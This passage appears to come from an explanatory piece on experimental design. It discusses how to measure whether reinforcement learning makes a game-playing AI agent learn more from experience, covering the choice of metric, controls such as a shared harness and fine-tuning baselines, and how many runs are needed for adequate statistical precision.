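In result A, training raised the score by 20 points, but Δ is zero because the model learns no more from experience than before. In result B, Δ is 15. However, a model that already scores 40 has less room to improve. As a share of the remaining distance to 100, the gain from experience in result A rose from 12.5% to 16.7%. Researchers would have to choose one measure in advance or report both.

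The base and trained models would need the same harness, and the base model would need enough examples of the command format to play, because otherwise better formatting after training could look like better learning. A third version, fine-tuned on the base model's own successful runs, would show whether reinforcement learning adds anything beyond practice on the same tasks. Researchers could also have the trained and base models continue from each other's records to separate collecting evidence from using it, as Mittal and colleagues did.

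The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. The gain of −5.1 for an agent without memory suggests that chance alone can move an average over 20 games and three trials by about five points. Δ combines four such averages, so its typical error would be about 5 × √4 = 10 points. Halving that error would take four times as many runs, or twelve trials of every game in each condition.
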